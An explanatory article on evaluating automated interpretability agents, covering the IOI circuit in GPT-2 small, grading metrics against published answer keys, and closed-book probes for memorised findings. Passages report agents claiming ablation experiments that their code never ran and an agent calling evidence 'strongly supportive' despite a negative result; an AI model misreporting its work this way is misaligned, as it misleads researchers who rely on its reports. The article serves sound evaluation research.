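# Evaluating automated interpretability agents: guarding against guessing and memorised explanations

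## What interpretability agents do and how they can be right for the wrong reason

An interpretability agent is a language-model system that runs experiments on another neural network, the target model, and writes an explanation of how some part of that network works. It automates a task in mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The field exists because engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Human researchers have explained a few mechanisms in detail, but each explanation took a team a long time. Agents might do the same work faster and on larger models.

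The obvious way to test an agent is to give it a mechanism that people have already explained and see whether it reaches the same explanation. But an agent can pass this test without learning anything from the target model.

### Heads, MLP layers and one published circuit

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token. These vectors form the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, using two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it assigns weights that sum to one across that token and the ones before it, then adds a transformed, weighted mix of their vectors to the current position. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.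 After the final layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers label a head by layer and number, counting both from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head in the tenth layer.

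The best-known explanation of a mechanism in GPT-2 small comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They studied indirect object identification (IOI), which includes completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of cases. To explain how, Wang and colleagues treated the model as a graph of connected components and looked for a circuit, meaning a subgraph responsible for one behaviour. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads in seven classes. When they replaced the output of the other heads with averages, which removes whatever varies from sentence to sentence, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance.

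Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) do the last step. At the final "to", they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the prediction. Wang and colleagues checked the copying separately by passing names directly through the weights that determine what each head outputs. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

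S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) steer the name movers towards Mary and away from John. The S stands for subject, here John. These heads attend to the second "John" and write a signal that lowers the name movers' attention to "John". When Wang and colleagues disrupted the signal, the name movers' attention moved back towards the first "John". The signal carries both the repeated name and its position, and the position matters more.

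Previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) are much earlier in the model. They attend to the token just before the current one, so at "went" they pick up information about the first "John". Induction heads later use this information to detect that "John" has already appeared.

MLP layers hardly feature in this account. Knocking out any single one after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them together destroyed the model's ability to do the task, and Wang and colleagues left open what these layers do. MLP layers are central to other circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) summarises one that completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". In that circuit, heads carry the 32 to the final position, and four late MLP layers raise the probability of every number above 32.

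### The tools

Attention patterns are the simplest evidence. Given a prompt, a head and a token position, the tool returns the weight the head places on each token. When the agent that Haklay and colleagues built examined head 9.9 at the final "to", it found a weight of 0.81 on "Joseph" in a sentence where Gregory was the giver, and 0.87 on "Ryan" in one where Kenneth was. These weights show where a head gets its information, but not what it does with it. GPT-2 small also has negative name movers, such as head 10.7, which attend to the same name as name movers like 9.9 but then lower its probability, so attention patterns alone don't distinguish the two.

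The logit lens shows what a component writes, as far as words can express it. It takes an intermediate vector $h$, such as one head's output, and applies the model's own final step to it as if no layers followed: $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h))$, where LN is the final normalisation and $W_U$ the matrix that turns vectors into vocabulary scores. For head 9.9 the result is very clean, and the attended name often gets a probability above 0.9. The lens suits components that write directly towards the output. It may return nothing legible for an S-inhibition head, because that head writes mostly position information for later heads to use, and no word in the vocabulary corresponds to a position.

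Activation patching tests whether a component causally affects a model's prediction. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, replaces the component's output with its output on a second prompt, and measures how the prediction changes. If the right answer becomes less probable, the component was supporting it; if it becomes more probable, the component was working against it. The second prompt determines what is tested. Putting new names in the same places tests whether the component carries a name's identity, while reordering the same names tests whether it carries position. A null result is hard to interpret because the component may do nothing, both prompts may have given it the same information, or the model may have compensated. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, performance fell by only 5% because backup heads took over the copying.

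### From labelling results to choosing experiments

Interpretability researchers first used language models as labellers. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried to describe single neurons, the units inside an MLP layer. They used a fixed workflow, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) recount in *Automated Interpretability*. One model received a sequence of tokens with the neuron's activation on each and wrote a short description of what the neuron fires on. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 do this for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and that just over 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. The team already wanted models that could form and test hypotheses as a researcher does.

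*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) took that step for vision models with a system called MAIA. It gave GPT-4V, a model that accepts images as well as text, a small library of functions and let it write its own experiments as Python programs. MAIA could fetch the images that most activate a neuron, generate new ones to see whether the neuron responds to a bowtie on a child as it does to one on a pet, or edit an existing picture, such as by adding antelope horns to a horse. Rott Shaham and colleagues wanted the system to run experiments because labels from a single pass are often unreliable as causal descriptions. They found that MAIA still needed human steering because it was prone to confirmation bias and to drawing conclusions from small samples.

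In the older one-shot system, which is still used as a baseline, researchers run a preset batch of experiments and give all the results to a language model, which writes its explanation in a single pass. An agent works in repeated rounds. The one that Haklay and colleagues built is given a task, some example prompts and one component. In each round, it analyses the results so far, writes down several hypotheses and requests experiments that should distinguish between them, including experiments on prompts it writes itself. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component.

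In 2026, researchers use agents to study both neurons and circuits. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact version of MAIA to label the visual concepts inside an image model, and the agent must conclude within 25 rounds. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, give an agent a circuit that has already been located and have it work out what each component does. They tested this on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model far larger than GPT-2 small. The agent explained eight components correctly when running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while on GPT-5.4 it got six right and three partly right.

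A specialised system may not be necessary. Chenhao Tan, in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, pointed out that general coding agents such as Claude Code will already look for a circuit on request. He said the bottleneck in 2025 was reviewing and trusting their work. Some of the agents he and his colleagues examined claimed to have run ablation studies (experiments that disable a component to see what breaks) that were not in their code. A write-up that mentions experiments is therefore weak evidence that the agent ran any.

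### Three routes to the same sentence

An agent might report that head 9.9 attends from the final "to" to the recipient's name and copies that name into the prediction. This explanation agrees with what Wang and colleagues published, and the agent could have produced it in at least three ways.

The first is analysis, in which the agent measures the head and bases its explanation on the measurements. In the run that Haklay and colleagues published for this head, the agent started from the attention weights and logit-lens readings above. It then tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names, added a third person and patched the head. Patching lowered the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16. The agent concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name. It also concluded that the head encodes structure and not the identity of particular names,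 which is hard to reconcile with the copying test of 2022. An agent reciting the paper would be unlikely to add that second conclusion, so it is some evidence that the agent did the analysis.

This isn't proof, because the agent could have relied on memorisation. When Haklay and colleagues asked its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, about the IOI circuit without tools or web access, it listed head 9.9 as a name mover that copies the correct name to the final position, so the model had the answer before the agent's first experiment.

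An agent can make an informed guess without the paper or the target model. Its instructions include the layer and head number, the token position of interest and a set of example sentences, each correctly continued by a name that occurred earlier. Attention heads move information between tokens, head 9.9 is late in the model, and somebody has already determined that it matters for the task. Almost the only sensible guess is that it copies the recipient's name to the end. The same reasoning gives the right answer for all three name movers but the wrong one for head 10.7, a negative name mover in the next layer. The agent's sentence about 9.9 doesn't reveal that the reasoning fails for 10.7.

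Real runs probably mix these. An agent that half-remembers the literature might propose the published role as its first hypothesis and then choose experiments that fit it. The experiments would be genuine, but the idea would still have come from training data. That need not be a fault, since human researchers also start from what they have read, but the agent should be willing to drop the idea if the measurements contradict it. For the purposes of an evaluation, an agent has analysed a head if it would have given a different explanation had the head behaved differently.

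People want agents to explain models that no one has explained yet, rather than known components such as head 9.9. For those models, an agent either has no memorised explanation to recall or recalls the wrong one. Pythia-160M, another small language model, also completes IOI sentences, and its published circuit includes a name mover head numbered 10.7. An agent that applied what it remembered about head 10.7 in GPT-2 small would report the opposite of what the Pythia head does.

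Guessing, unlike memorisation, carries over to a new model, which arguably makes it the worse problem. The guess will sound as sensible as it did on the old model, and there is no paper to check it against. It will also tend to miss what was worth finding. Anyone can work out a procedure for IOI from the example sentence: collect the names, discard the repeated one, output the one that remains. The three main classes of head in the published circuit match those three steps. But the circuit also contains heads that work against the correct answer, and backups that start copying only when the name movers fail. Wang and colleagues found both by experiment, and the example sentence gives no hint of either. Barez and colleagues worry about deceptive behaviour that goes undetected because nobody understands the mechanism behind it. A guess describes how a model would sensibly do its task, and an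 inspector looking for such behaviour cannot assume the model works that way.

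## How agents are graded against published explanations

Evaluators commonly grade an agent by replication, meaning how well its explanations match published ones. They use models that people have already studied because they would otherwise have no explanation to compare the agent's with.

### Why evaluators use replication

Evaluators can use a published circuit as an answer key. Human researchers have already run the experiments and written down what each component does, so evaluators can reuse their conclusions with almost no extra work. Published work also gives people something to check an agent's work against. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which has agents reproduce astrophysics papers task by task, starts from the sensible idea that people should check that an agent's work is correct before relying on it for new research.

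Grading can be cheap too. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. They worked with the papers' authors to break the replications down into 8,316 items that a grader can pass or fail. A human expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, while a language-model judge did it for about $66. The judge's F1 score against human grades was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Model judges can also grade short descriptions of components. In a comparison by Khan and colleagues, agreement between their model judges and human raters on such descriptions was 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

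Unlike most interpretability tests, PaperBench gives the agent the paper, and the agent earns points by writing code that reproduces the paper's conclusion. Graders run that code on a fresh machine so that they can tell real results from numbers the agent typed in. Starace and colleagues also banned the original authors' code, and scored 10 of their 646 runs as zero for using banned resources. In a typical interpretability test, the evaluator withholds only the published conclusion and grades only the agent's final explanation, so an agent that remembers the paper starts with most of the answer.

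### Six circuits and their answer keys

Haklay and colleagues turned each of six published circuit analyses into an answer key that sorts the circuit's components into groups and describes what each group does.

| Task | Target model | Example and correct continuation | Components in the key | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | "John gave a drink to" → "Mary" | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | same task | 14 heads | 7 |
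| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | "from the year 1732 to the year 17" → a number above 32 | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | "The Chief Executive Officer -> CE" → "O" | 8 heads | 3 |
| Colored objects | a larger GPT-2 (listed as XL) | "What color is the pencil? A:" → "blue" | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | "Box F contains the" → "apple" | 61 heads | 4 |

In the last two tasks, the prompt first lists several objects with their colours or boxes, and the model has to retrieve the right one.

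A component's role depends on the task. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 of GPT-2 small are induction heads in the published explanation of indirect object identification (IOI), but in the explanation of the greater-than task they carry the start year to the end of the sentence. So the agent has to explain what a component does for one behaviour, and a correct general description of the head might not match the published explanation.

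The keys also simplify the circuits. Wang and colleagues put 26 heads in the IOI circuit, but the key lists only 18 because it leaves out the backup name movers. In the entity-tracking key, 40 of the 61 heads belong to a single group, so that group dominates any average over heads. Two other heads appear in more than one group, and one of them, head 11.23, appears in three. A scoring rule that allows only one role per head has no single right answer for these two.

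### From single components to groups

The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, doesn't have to find the circuit. For each component, Haklay and colleagues give it 20 prompts for the task and some initial attention and logit-lens results. It then works in the rounds described earlier.

Its instructions call for two to five hypotheses in each round and require activation patching. The final explanation should cover most of the prompts, distinguish correlations from causal findings, and include a summary of one to three sentences.

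After explaining every component, the agent sorts them into clusters by function. It must place each component in a cluster and give each cluster a name, a short description and a summary of the evidence. This second step tests whether the agent can recognise that several heads do the same job. The human researchers also grouped heads by function when they presented their findings.

GPT-5, acting as the judge, reads an explanation and picks the published description that fits it best. The evaluator then checks whether that description belongs to the component being explained. Language model outputs vary between runs, so Haklay and colleagues ran the analysis three times and clustered each run's results five times, giving 15 sets of clusters per task.

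### Three scores, worked by hand

Haklay and colleagues report three scores, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another. For example, suppose an agent explains six heads from the IOI circuit as follows.

| Head | Published group | The agent's explanation | Group the judge picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Name mover | Copies the recipient's name to the end | Name mover |
| 9.9 | Name mover | Copies the recipient's name to the end | Name mover |
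| 10.7 | Negative name mover | Copies the recipient's name to the end | Name mover |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | Lowers the probability of the recipient's name | Negative name mover |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | Turns later heads away from the repeated name | S-inhibition |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | Detects that a name has appeared twice | Duplicate token |

(Duplicate-token heads are an early group in the IOI circuit that detects repeated names.)

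**Component functionality accuracy** is the share of components whose explanation the judge matches to the right published group. Here the judge matches four of the six heads correctly and gets heads 10.7 and 8.6 wrong, so the score is 4/6, or 0.67.

Now suppose the agent sorts the heads into three clusters:

- 9.6, 9.9 and 10.7, which "copy the recipient's name";
- 11.10, which "lowers the probability of the recipient's name";
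- 7.3 and 8.6, which "detect the repeated name".

**Cluster functionality accuracy** grades the descriptions of these clusters. One simple way to calculate it is to let each component inherit its cluster's description. Call the agent's clusters $C_1, C_2, \ldots$ and their descriptions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$. Let $P_1, P_2, \ldots$ be the published groups and $J(d_k)$ the number of the published group that the judge picks for description $d_k$. With $N$ components in total,

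$$\text{cluster functionality accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \left|C_k \cap P_{J(d_k)}\right|.$$

The score is the fraction of components that belong to the group the judge matches to their cluster. The judge matches the first cluster to the name movers, and two of its three heads are name movers. It matches the second cluster, which contains only 11.10, correctly. It matches the third to the duplicate-token heads, but neither of its heads, 7.3 and 8.6, is one. The score is (2 + 1 + 0)/6 = 0.50. The agent had explained 7.3 correctly when it described that head alone, but lost the credit when it summarised 7.3 together with 8.6.

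The same answers would score 0.56 if an evaluator calculated the correct share within each cluster and then averaged over the clusters, because the single head in the second cluster would count as much as the three in the first combined. Anyone comparing two evaluations needs to know which method each one uses.

**Component assignment accuracy** leaves the descriptions out and looks only at which components the agent grouped together. The evaluator pairs each cluster with at most one published group, and each group with at most one cluster, in whatever way gives the largest total overlap:

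$$\text{component assignment accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\max_{\pi}\sum_k \left|C_k \cap P_{\pi(k)}\right|,$$

where $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing. The overlaps in the example are:

| Agent's cluster | Name movers | Negative name movers | S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9, 10.7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 11.10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7.3, 8.6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The best pairing runs down the diagonal and gives (2 + 1 + 2)/6 = 0.83. With three clusters, it is easy to find by eye. For larger circuits, the Hungarian method, a standard algorithm, finds the best pairing without trying every one.

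The one-to-one rule stops an agent from raising its score by making its clusters very large or very small. If the agent put all six heads in one cluster, that cluster could pair with only one published group, and the score would be 2/6. If it gave every head its own cluster, only three of the six clusters could pair with a published group, and the score would be 3/6.

In this example the agent scores highest on grouping, even though it misdescribed a whole cluster. Assignment accuracy can show that an agent noticed which heads behave alike, but not that it understood what they do. The other two scores test understanding, but only coarsely, because the judge chooses from the few descriptions in the key: six for IOI in GPT-2 small and two for greater-than. A vague explanation can earn the same credit as a precise one if both are closest to the right description.

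### The agent did no better than a single pass

The agent made 6,382 tool calls across the evaluation, and its explanations looked competitive with those of the human experts. But Haklay and colleagues also tested a one-shot system that ran no experiments of its own, and it performed about as well as the agent.

Scores varied substantially from run to run, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference between the two. Still, an agent that designs its own experiments ought to have some advantage, and several things could explain why none appeared.

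The fixed results may have been enough to match the published description. For head 9.9, the attention and logit-lens readings that the agent received at the start already pointed to a name mover. After further experiments, the agent also reported that the head doesn't respond to non-human entities such as companies, and that it favours the first-mentioned name when there are several candidates. Neither detail is in the published description, so reporting them gave the agent no grading advantage over the one-shot system.

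Alternatively, the agent may have done better research that the scores couldn't measure. Haklay and colleagues regard the agent's ability to test and revise its hypotheses as a key advantage, but acknowledge that their evaluation cannot directly reward it. An agent that skipped the compulsory patching experiments and guessed correctly would score the same as one that ran them.

Khan and colleagues saw something similar when they compared their own agent, HyVE, with the general coding agent Claude Code. HyVE follows a fixed cycle of observing a component, forming a hypothesis and testing it causally, while Claude Code could choose its own method. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 31 circuits, and both identified the circuit's overall task with an accuracy of 0.767. But Claude Code ran a causal experiment in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out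 the task from the examples without loading the target model. HyVE scored higher on the roles of individual components, but the task score did not reflect the difference in method.

As an alternative, *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a system that checks a research agent's code and data along with its report. In one IOI replication, the agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the claim, although its circuit's measured performance was -4.2%. In a study of how models handle unanswerable questions, disabling the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. A judge that compared only the conclusions with a published paper could have passed both.

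The most worrying explanation for the tie is that neither system needed the evidence. Both run on Claude Opus 4.1, which can recite the IOI circuit from memory, and memory or a good guess would help both equally. Memory and guessing can't fully explain the scores, because both systems did worse when Haklay and colleagues scrambled the experimental results heavily enough. But they could account for a large part of each score and hide any benefit from the agent's experiments.

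### Whether experiments help in other tests

If running more experiments improves explanations, the improvement should be easier to see when the answers are unpublished or the score doesn't depend on a published answer. Some evidence supports this, but it is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers.

The cleanest comparison comes from Khan and colleagues, who tested HyVE on 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. They removed the step in which it tests its hypotheses and let it keep its first guess. Accuracy at identifying the overall task fell for all four language models they tried:

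| Model driving the agent | Task accuracy with testing | Without testing | Description score with testing | Without testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The description score measures how well the agent describes individual components. Testing helped Claude and Gemini noticeably and the other two models very little. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans for its experiments, but only 52% of its code runs finished without an error, compared with 93% for Claude, so many of its plans never produced usable evidence. The stripped-down agent still chose what to observe, which a one-shot system can't do. The table therefore measures the value of testing a hypothesis, not the full difference between an agent and a one-shot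 system.

Larger gains appear in work on sparse autoencoder features, which are patterns that a separately trained network extracts from a model's activations so that only a few are active at a time. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that writes sentences and measures whether they activate a feature. The paper compared the agent's explanations with single-pass explanations from Neuronpedia, a platform for such features, using GPT-5 for both. It scored each explanation by whether new text written from it activated the feature. The agent scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and layer, with 0.67 to Neuronpedia's 0.12 at layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B.

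That result somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, because the agent practises writing text to activate the feature during its investigation. Han and colleagues also measured how well each explanation predicts the feature's activations on held-out text. The agent's lead on this measure ranged from 0 to 0.18. With only ten features per layer, the smaller leads could easily be noise.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) make a third comparison in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. They had an agent revise a one-shot explanation of each feature up to four times, then ranked all the versions on seven measures. A revised version came top for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if the original and four revisions were equally good and the ranking were random, a revision would still come top 80%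 of the time, so these win rates don't establish that revision helped. Individual cases are more persuasive. For one feature, the original explanation mentioned technology and troubleshooting but missed that the text was in informal French, and all four revisions corrected this.

These studies make it likely that experiments improve explanations, though how much varies a lot with the model and the measure. They don't settle why the agent and the one-shot system tied on the six published circuits, because they cover different targets and use different scores. To credit the experiments for a score, an evaluator should at least run a one-shot baseline on the same underlying model, with the same number of attempts as the agent. Comparing the agent with a one-shot system showed that 6,382 tool calls made very little difference to the score.

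## Testing whether the model already knows the published answer

The agent and the one-shot system may have tied because Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised the published circuits. An evaluator can check this with a closed-book probe, asking the underlying model for the answer without tools, web access or experimental results. The probe takes only a few API calls, so it makes sense to run it before the agent.

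### How to run a closed-book probe

Haklay and colleagues tested Claude with one long prompt. They named the IOI circuit, gave the sentence about Mary and John as an example, and asked for every attention head in the circuit, the role of each, and the steps the circuit takes to reach the right name. They also gave Claude a scratchpad to reason in before it answered.

That was enough to expose recall of a famous circuit. Less famous circuits need more care, because a failure to recall is much harder to interpret than a success. A fuller procedure would be:

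1. Use the exact model version that drives the agent, and turn off search. Otherwise a right answer could come from a page the model has just looked up.
2. Name the target model as well as the task. "The IOI circuit" could mean the one in GPT-2 small or the one in Pythia-160M, and their answer keys differ.
3. Ask in both directions: which heads copy the name, and what does head 9.9 do? The agent faces the second question, since it gets one component at a time.
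4. Write one version that lets the model say it doesn't know and another that demands a best guess. The first discourages invention, but it also hides half-remembered answers.
5. Ask the same questions about a circuit that nobody had published when the model's training ended. If the model gets those right too, the questions are giving the answers away.
6. Repeat every version, because replies vary.

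The number of repeats determines how much a clean result is worth. Suppose the model would recite the answer in a fraction $p$ of its replies. If $n$ independent replies contain no recall, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a model shows no sign of recall in ten replies, its true recall rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After thirty such replies, the limit is 9.5%. An agent that analyses 18 heads could remember something at any of them, so three or four replies without recall are weak evidence that it won't.

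To score a reply, the evaluator breaks it into pairs of a component index (such as a head number) and a role, and counts a pair as right only if both parts match the answer key. A correct index is stronger evidence that the model knows the published answer, because the example sentence gives clues to the roles but not to the head numbers. A reply with plausible roles and no head numbers, such as the one Claude gave about the Entity Tracking circuit, may be an informed guess. The evaluator should also count wrong pairs, because a model could otherwise raise its score by listing many heads.

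### What Claude Opus 4.1 remembered

The table compares the published IOI key with the replies that Haklay and colleagues printed from Claude and from GPT-5, their judge.

| Published group | Heads in the key | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | all three | 9.6, 9.9 |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | none | 10.7 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | all four | 7.9; wrongly adds 7.6 |
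| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | all three; wrongly adds 1.4 and 2.2 | none |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | both | none; wrongly gives 0.1 and 0.10 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | all four | 5.8, 6.9 |
| Heads in the right group | 18 | 16 | 6 |

Claude put 16 of the 18 heads in the right group and left out the other two, both negative name movers. It also wrongly listed two heads as duplicate-token heads: 1.4, which is not in the key, and 2.2, which it also listed correctly as a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues say Claude recalled all the roles, which slightly overstates what the reply they printed shows. However, that reply stops after the induction heads, before the step-by-step account they had asked for, so the missing group may have come later.

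Claude also identified the target model as GPT-2 small and named Wang and colleagues' paper, though neither was in the prompt. It wrote in its scratchpad that the target model should predict the repeated name, which is backwards, but its final answer got this right. Evaluators should probably score only the final answer and use the scratchpad for diagnosis.

Luck can't explain the head numbers. Suppose a network has $H$ heads, $g$ of them belong to a group, and a reply assigns $k$ heads to that group at random. The probability of getting at least $m$ of them right is

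$$P(\text{at least } m) = \sum_{j=m}^{\min(g,k)} \frac{\binom{g}{j}\binom{H-g}{k-j}}{\binom{H}{k}}.$$

GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Claude named three heads as name movers and all three were right, so the sum has a single term:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{144}{3}} = \frac{1}{487{,}344}.$$

Copying heads tend to come late, so a sensible guesser would focus on the later layers. But even someone choosing at random from only the last three layers, which hold 36 heads, would name the right three with a probability of 1 in 7,140. The formula also accounts for extra heads in the answer. Claude listed five duplicate-token heads, including the three real ones, and five heads chosen at random from the whole network would include all three with a probability of about 1 in 48,700.

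So Claude had memorised at least this circuit, though the probe doesn't establish that the agent used that memory.

### A judge that has read the paper

GPT-5 recalled less of the published answer. It named ten heads with roles and put six of them in the right group. A strict scorer would accept only five, because GPT-5 wrote that head 10.7 makes the subject's name less likely, when it makes the recipient's name less likely. It called the tenth head, 10.10, a backup name mover, a group that the answer key leaves out. It also wrongly credited the work to Anthropic. Still, this was recall, because the probability that two heads picked at random would both be among the three name movers is 1 in 3,432.

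The judge is supposed to match the agent's explanation to a published description, but it may get the match right by recalling published findings instead. For example, the agent's final explanation of head 9.9 begins with "Layer 9, Head 9". If the judge sees that label and remembers that 9.9 is a name mover, it can pick the right description however poor the explanation is. Vague explanations would benefit most from this.

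The bias could also lower the scores of an agent that did the analysis properly. GPT-5 recalled heads 0.1 and 0.10 as previous-token heads, but they detect duplicate tokens. It might therefore reject a correct explanation of head 0.1 in favour of the wrong description.

This is only a possibility, but the evaluator can easily test for it. The evaluator can first remove all layer and head numbers from the explanations, have the judge score them again, and compare the results. The next test is to attach wrong numbers, for example by labelling the explanation of head 9.9 as head 7.3. A judge that relies on the text should make the same choices each time. If its choices change with the numbers, the evaluator should keep the numbers out of everything the judge reads.

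### Signs of recall in the agent's own output

Haklay and colleagues warn that an evaluator who doesn't test for memorisation can easily miss it. Claude did not mention recognising the IOI task in its analyses, and most of its explanations didn't use the IOI paper's terms. Both systems also made mistakes, which is surprising if the model behind them knew the answers.

None of this is good evidence against recall. The agent's instructions required it to base its hypotheses and conclusions only on experimental results, so an agent that followed them would not mention a paper it remembered. Different wording is weak evidence because language models paraphrase easily. The mistakes are also consistent with recall, since an agent that simply recited Claude's reply would get heads 10.7 and 11.10 wrong and score 16 out of 18. An agent that used its memory only some of the time could score much lower.

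The one exception was the one-shot system's explanation of head 9.9, which said the head was "effectively implementing a 'name mover' pattern". Wang and colleagues introduced that phrase, and it doesn't appear in attention weights or word probabilities, so the system must have got it from training data. It may still have worked out what the head does from the evidence and then used the established name, as a human researcher would. Evaluators who search transcripts for such terms should choose ones that point to this paper, such as "name mover" and "S-inhibition", rather than terms used throughout the field, such as "induction head".

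Errors can be stronger evidence of memorisation than vocabulary. In the probe, Claude listed head 2.2 as a duplicate-token head, but in the published analysis it attends to the previous token. If the agent made the same mistake after measuring the head's attention, memory would be the most likely source. Claims about components the agent hasn't examined are also suspicious, such as a description of what head 10.7 does in a run that tested only head 9.9.

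In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) used this kind of transcript search at a larger scale and on newer models. They had coding agents rebuild published biological AI tools without internet access, giving them either the paper's abstract or its full text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched all 72 transcripts for implementation details that weren't in the supplied material. The researchers told it to ignore standard design choices and mere mentions of the paper, and to report clear evidence of prior knowledge only if the agent had accurately reproduced several non-obvious details. It found clear evidence in 7 runs and suggestive evidence in 17.

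The flags mostly fell where one would expect. ProteinMPNN, a protein design tool from 2022 with public code, was flagged in 17 of 24 runs, compared with 4 of 24 for a tool released in 2025. Given only the ProteinMPNN abstract, Claude Opus 5 was flagged in all three runs, and on average 6.3% of the code in its workspace matched the original in stretches of at least 25 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol had no flags and no measurable overlap in the same condition. Evaluators therefore can't assume that two frontier models have memorised the same papers.

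But the search had no verified cases to calibrate against, so its error rates are unknown. Some of its flags may be false alarms. The reader flagged 14 of 36 runs in which the agent had the full paper and 10 of 36 in which it had only the abstract, so it may have mistaken what the agent had just read for something it remembered. It also flagged five of six ProteinMPNN runs by Qwen3.8, even though the code from those runs overlapped with the original by at most 0.2%. Muthupandiyan and colleagues treat their results as moderate evidence and don't claim to know how much memory contributed to the agents' success. The same caution should apply to interpretability transcripts, where the finding to look for may be a single sentence.

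### How well general memorisation tests work

Researchers have developed many tests for whether a language model saw a particular text in training. Some need only the model's output, so they would work on a commercial model like Claude, but their error rates are high.

*Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) compared four such tests on six models. The main data were passages of about 500 characters from roughly 200 scientific papers. Half came from late 2020, so the models had probably seen them, and half came from after the models' training ended. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model on several tests.

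| What the model had to do | Flagged among passages it had probably seen | Flagged among unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the original out of three paraphrases | 91.8% | 82.3% |
| Fill in a missing name | 64.3% | 60.4% |
| Rank the original, a paraphrase and a random passage | 46.9% | 34.4% |
| Continue the passage | 0% | 0% |

Across models, the area under the curve was about 0.5, which is no better than chance. This area is the probability that a test ranks a random seen passage above a random unseen one. Newer models tended to score higher on both seen and unseen passages, because a capable model can often work out the right answer for a passage it has never seen. The models in this comparison are now old, but this problem is likely to get worse as models improve.

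These tests also answer a slightly different question, which is whether the text of a particular paper was in the training data. An evaluator of interpretability agents mainly needs to know whether Claude can produce the finding. The two can differ because Claude could have seen the paper and forgotten the heads, or learned about them from a tutorial.

Completion tests come closer to this. The evaluator gives the model the start of a text and checks whether it reproduces the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often these tests give wrong results, using seven small open-weight models and mathematics problems. To measure false alarms, it used 60 competition problems from 2025 and 2026, most of which the models could not have seen. When the models received the first 60% of each problem, none reproduced the rest exactly, but a looser criterion, based on the longest sequence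 of words in common, flagged 2.1% of cases. When they received 80%, exact matches rose to 8.6%, because the remainder was often a stock request such as "Find m+n".

The looser criterion was least reliable when the remainder was short. On an older benchmark, it flagged 31.5% of problems for one Qwen model when at most eight words were left, and 5.5% when at least 25 were left. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) also warns that a short match alone doesn't establish memorisation, because capable models often produce short passages that they never saw. A published finding such as "copies the recipient's name to the end" is only seven words long, so completing it correctly is almost no evidence that a model memorised it.

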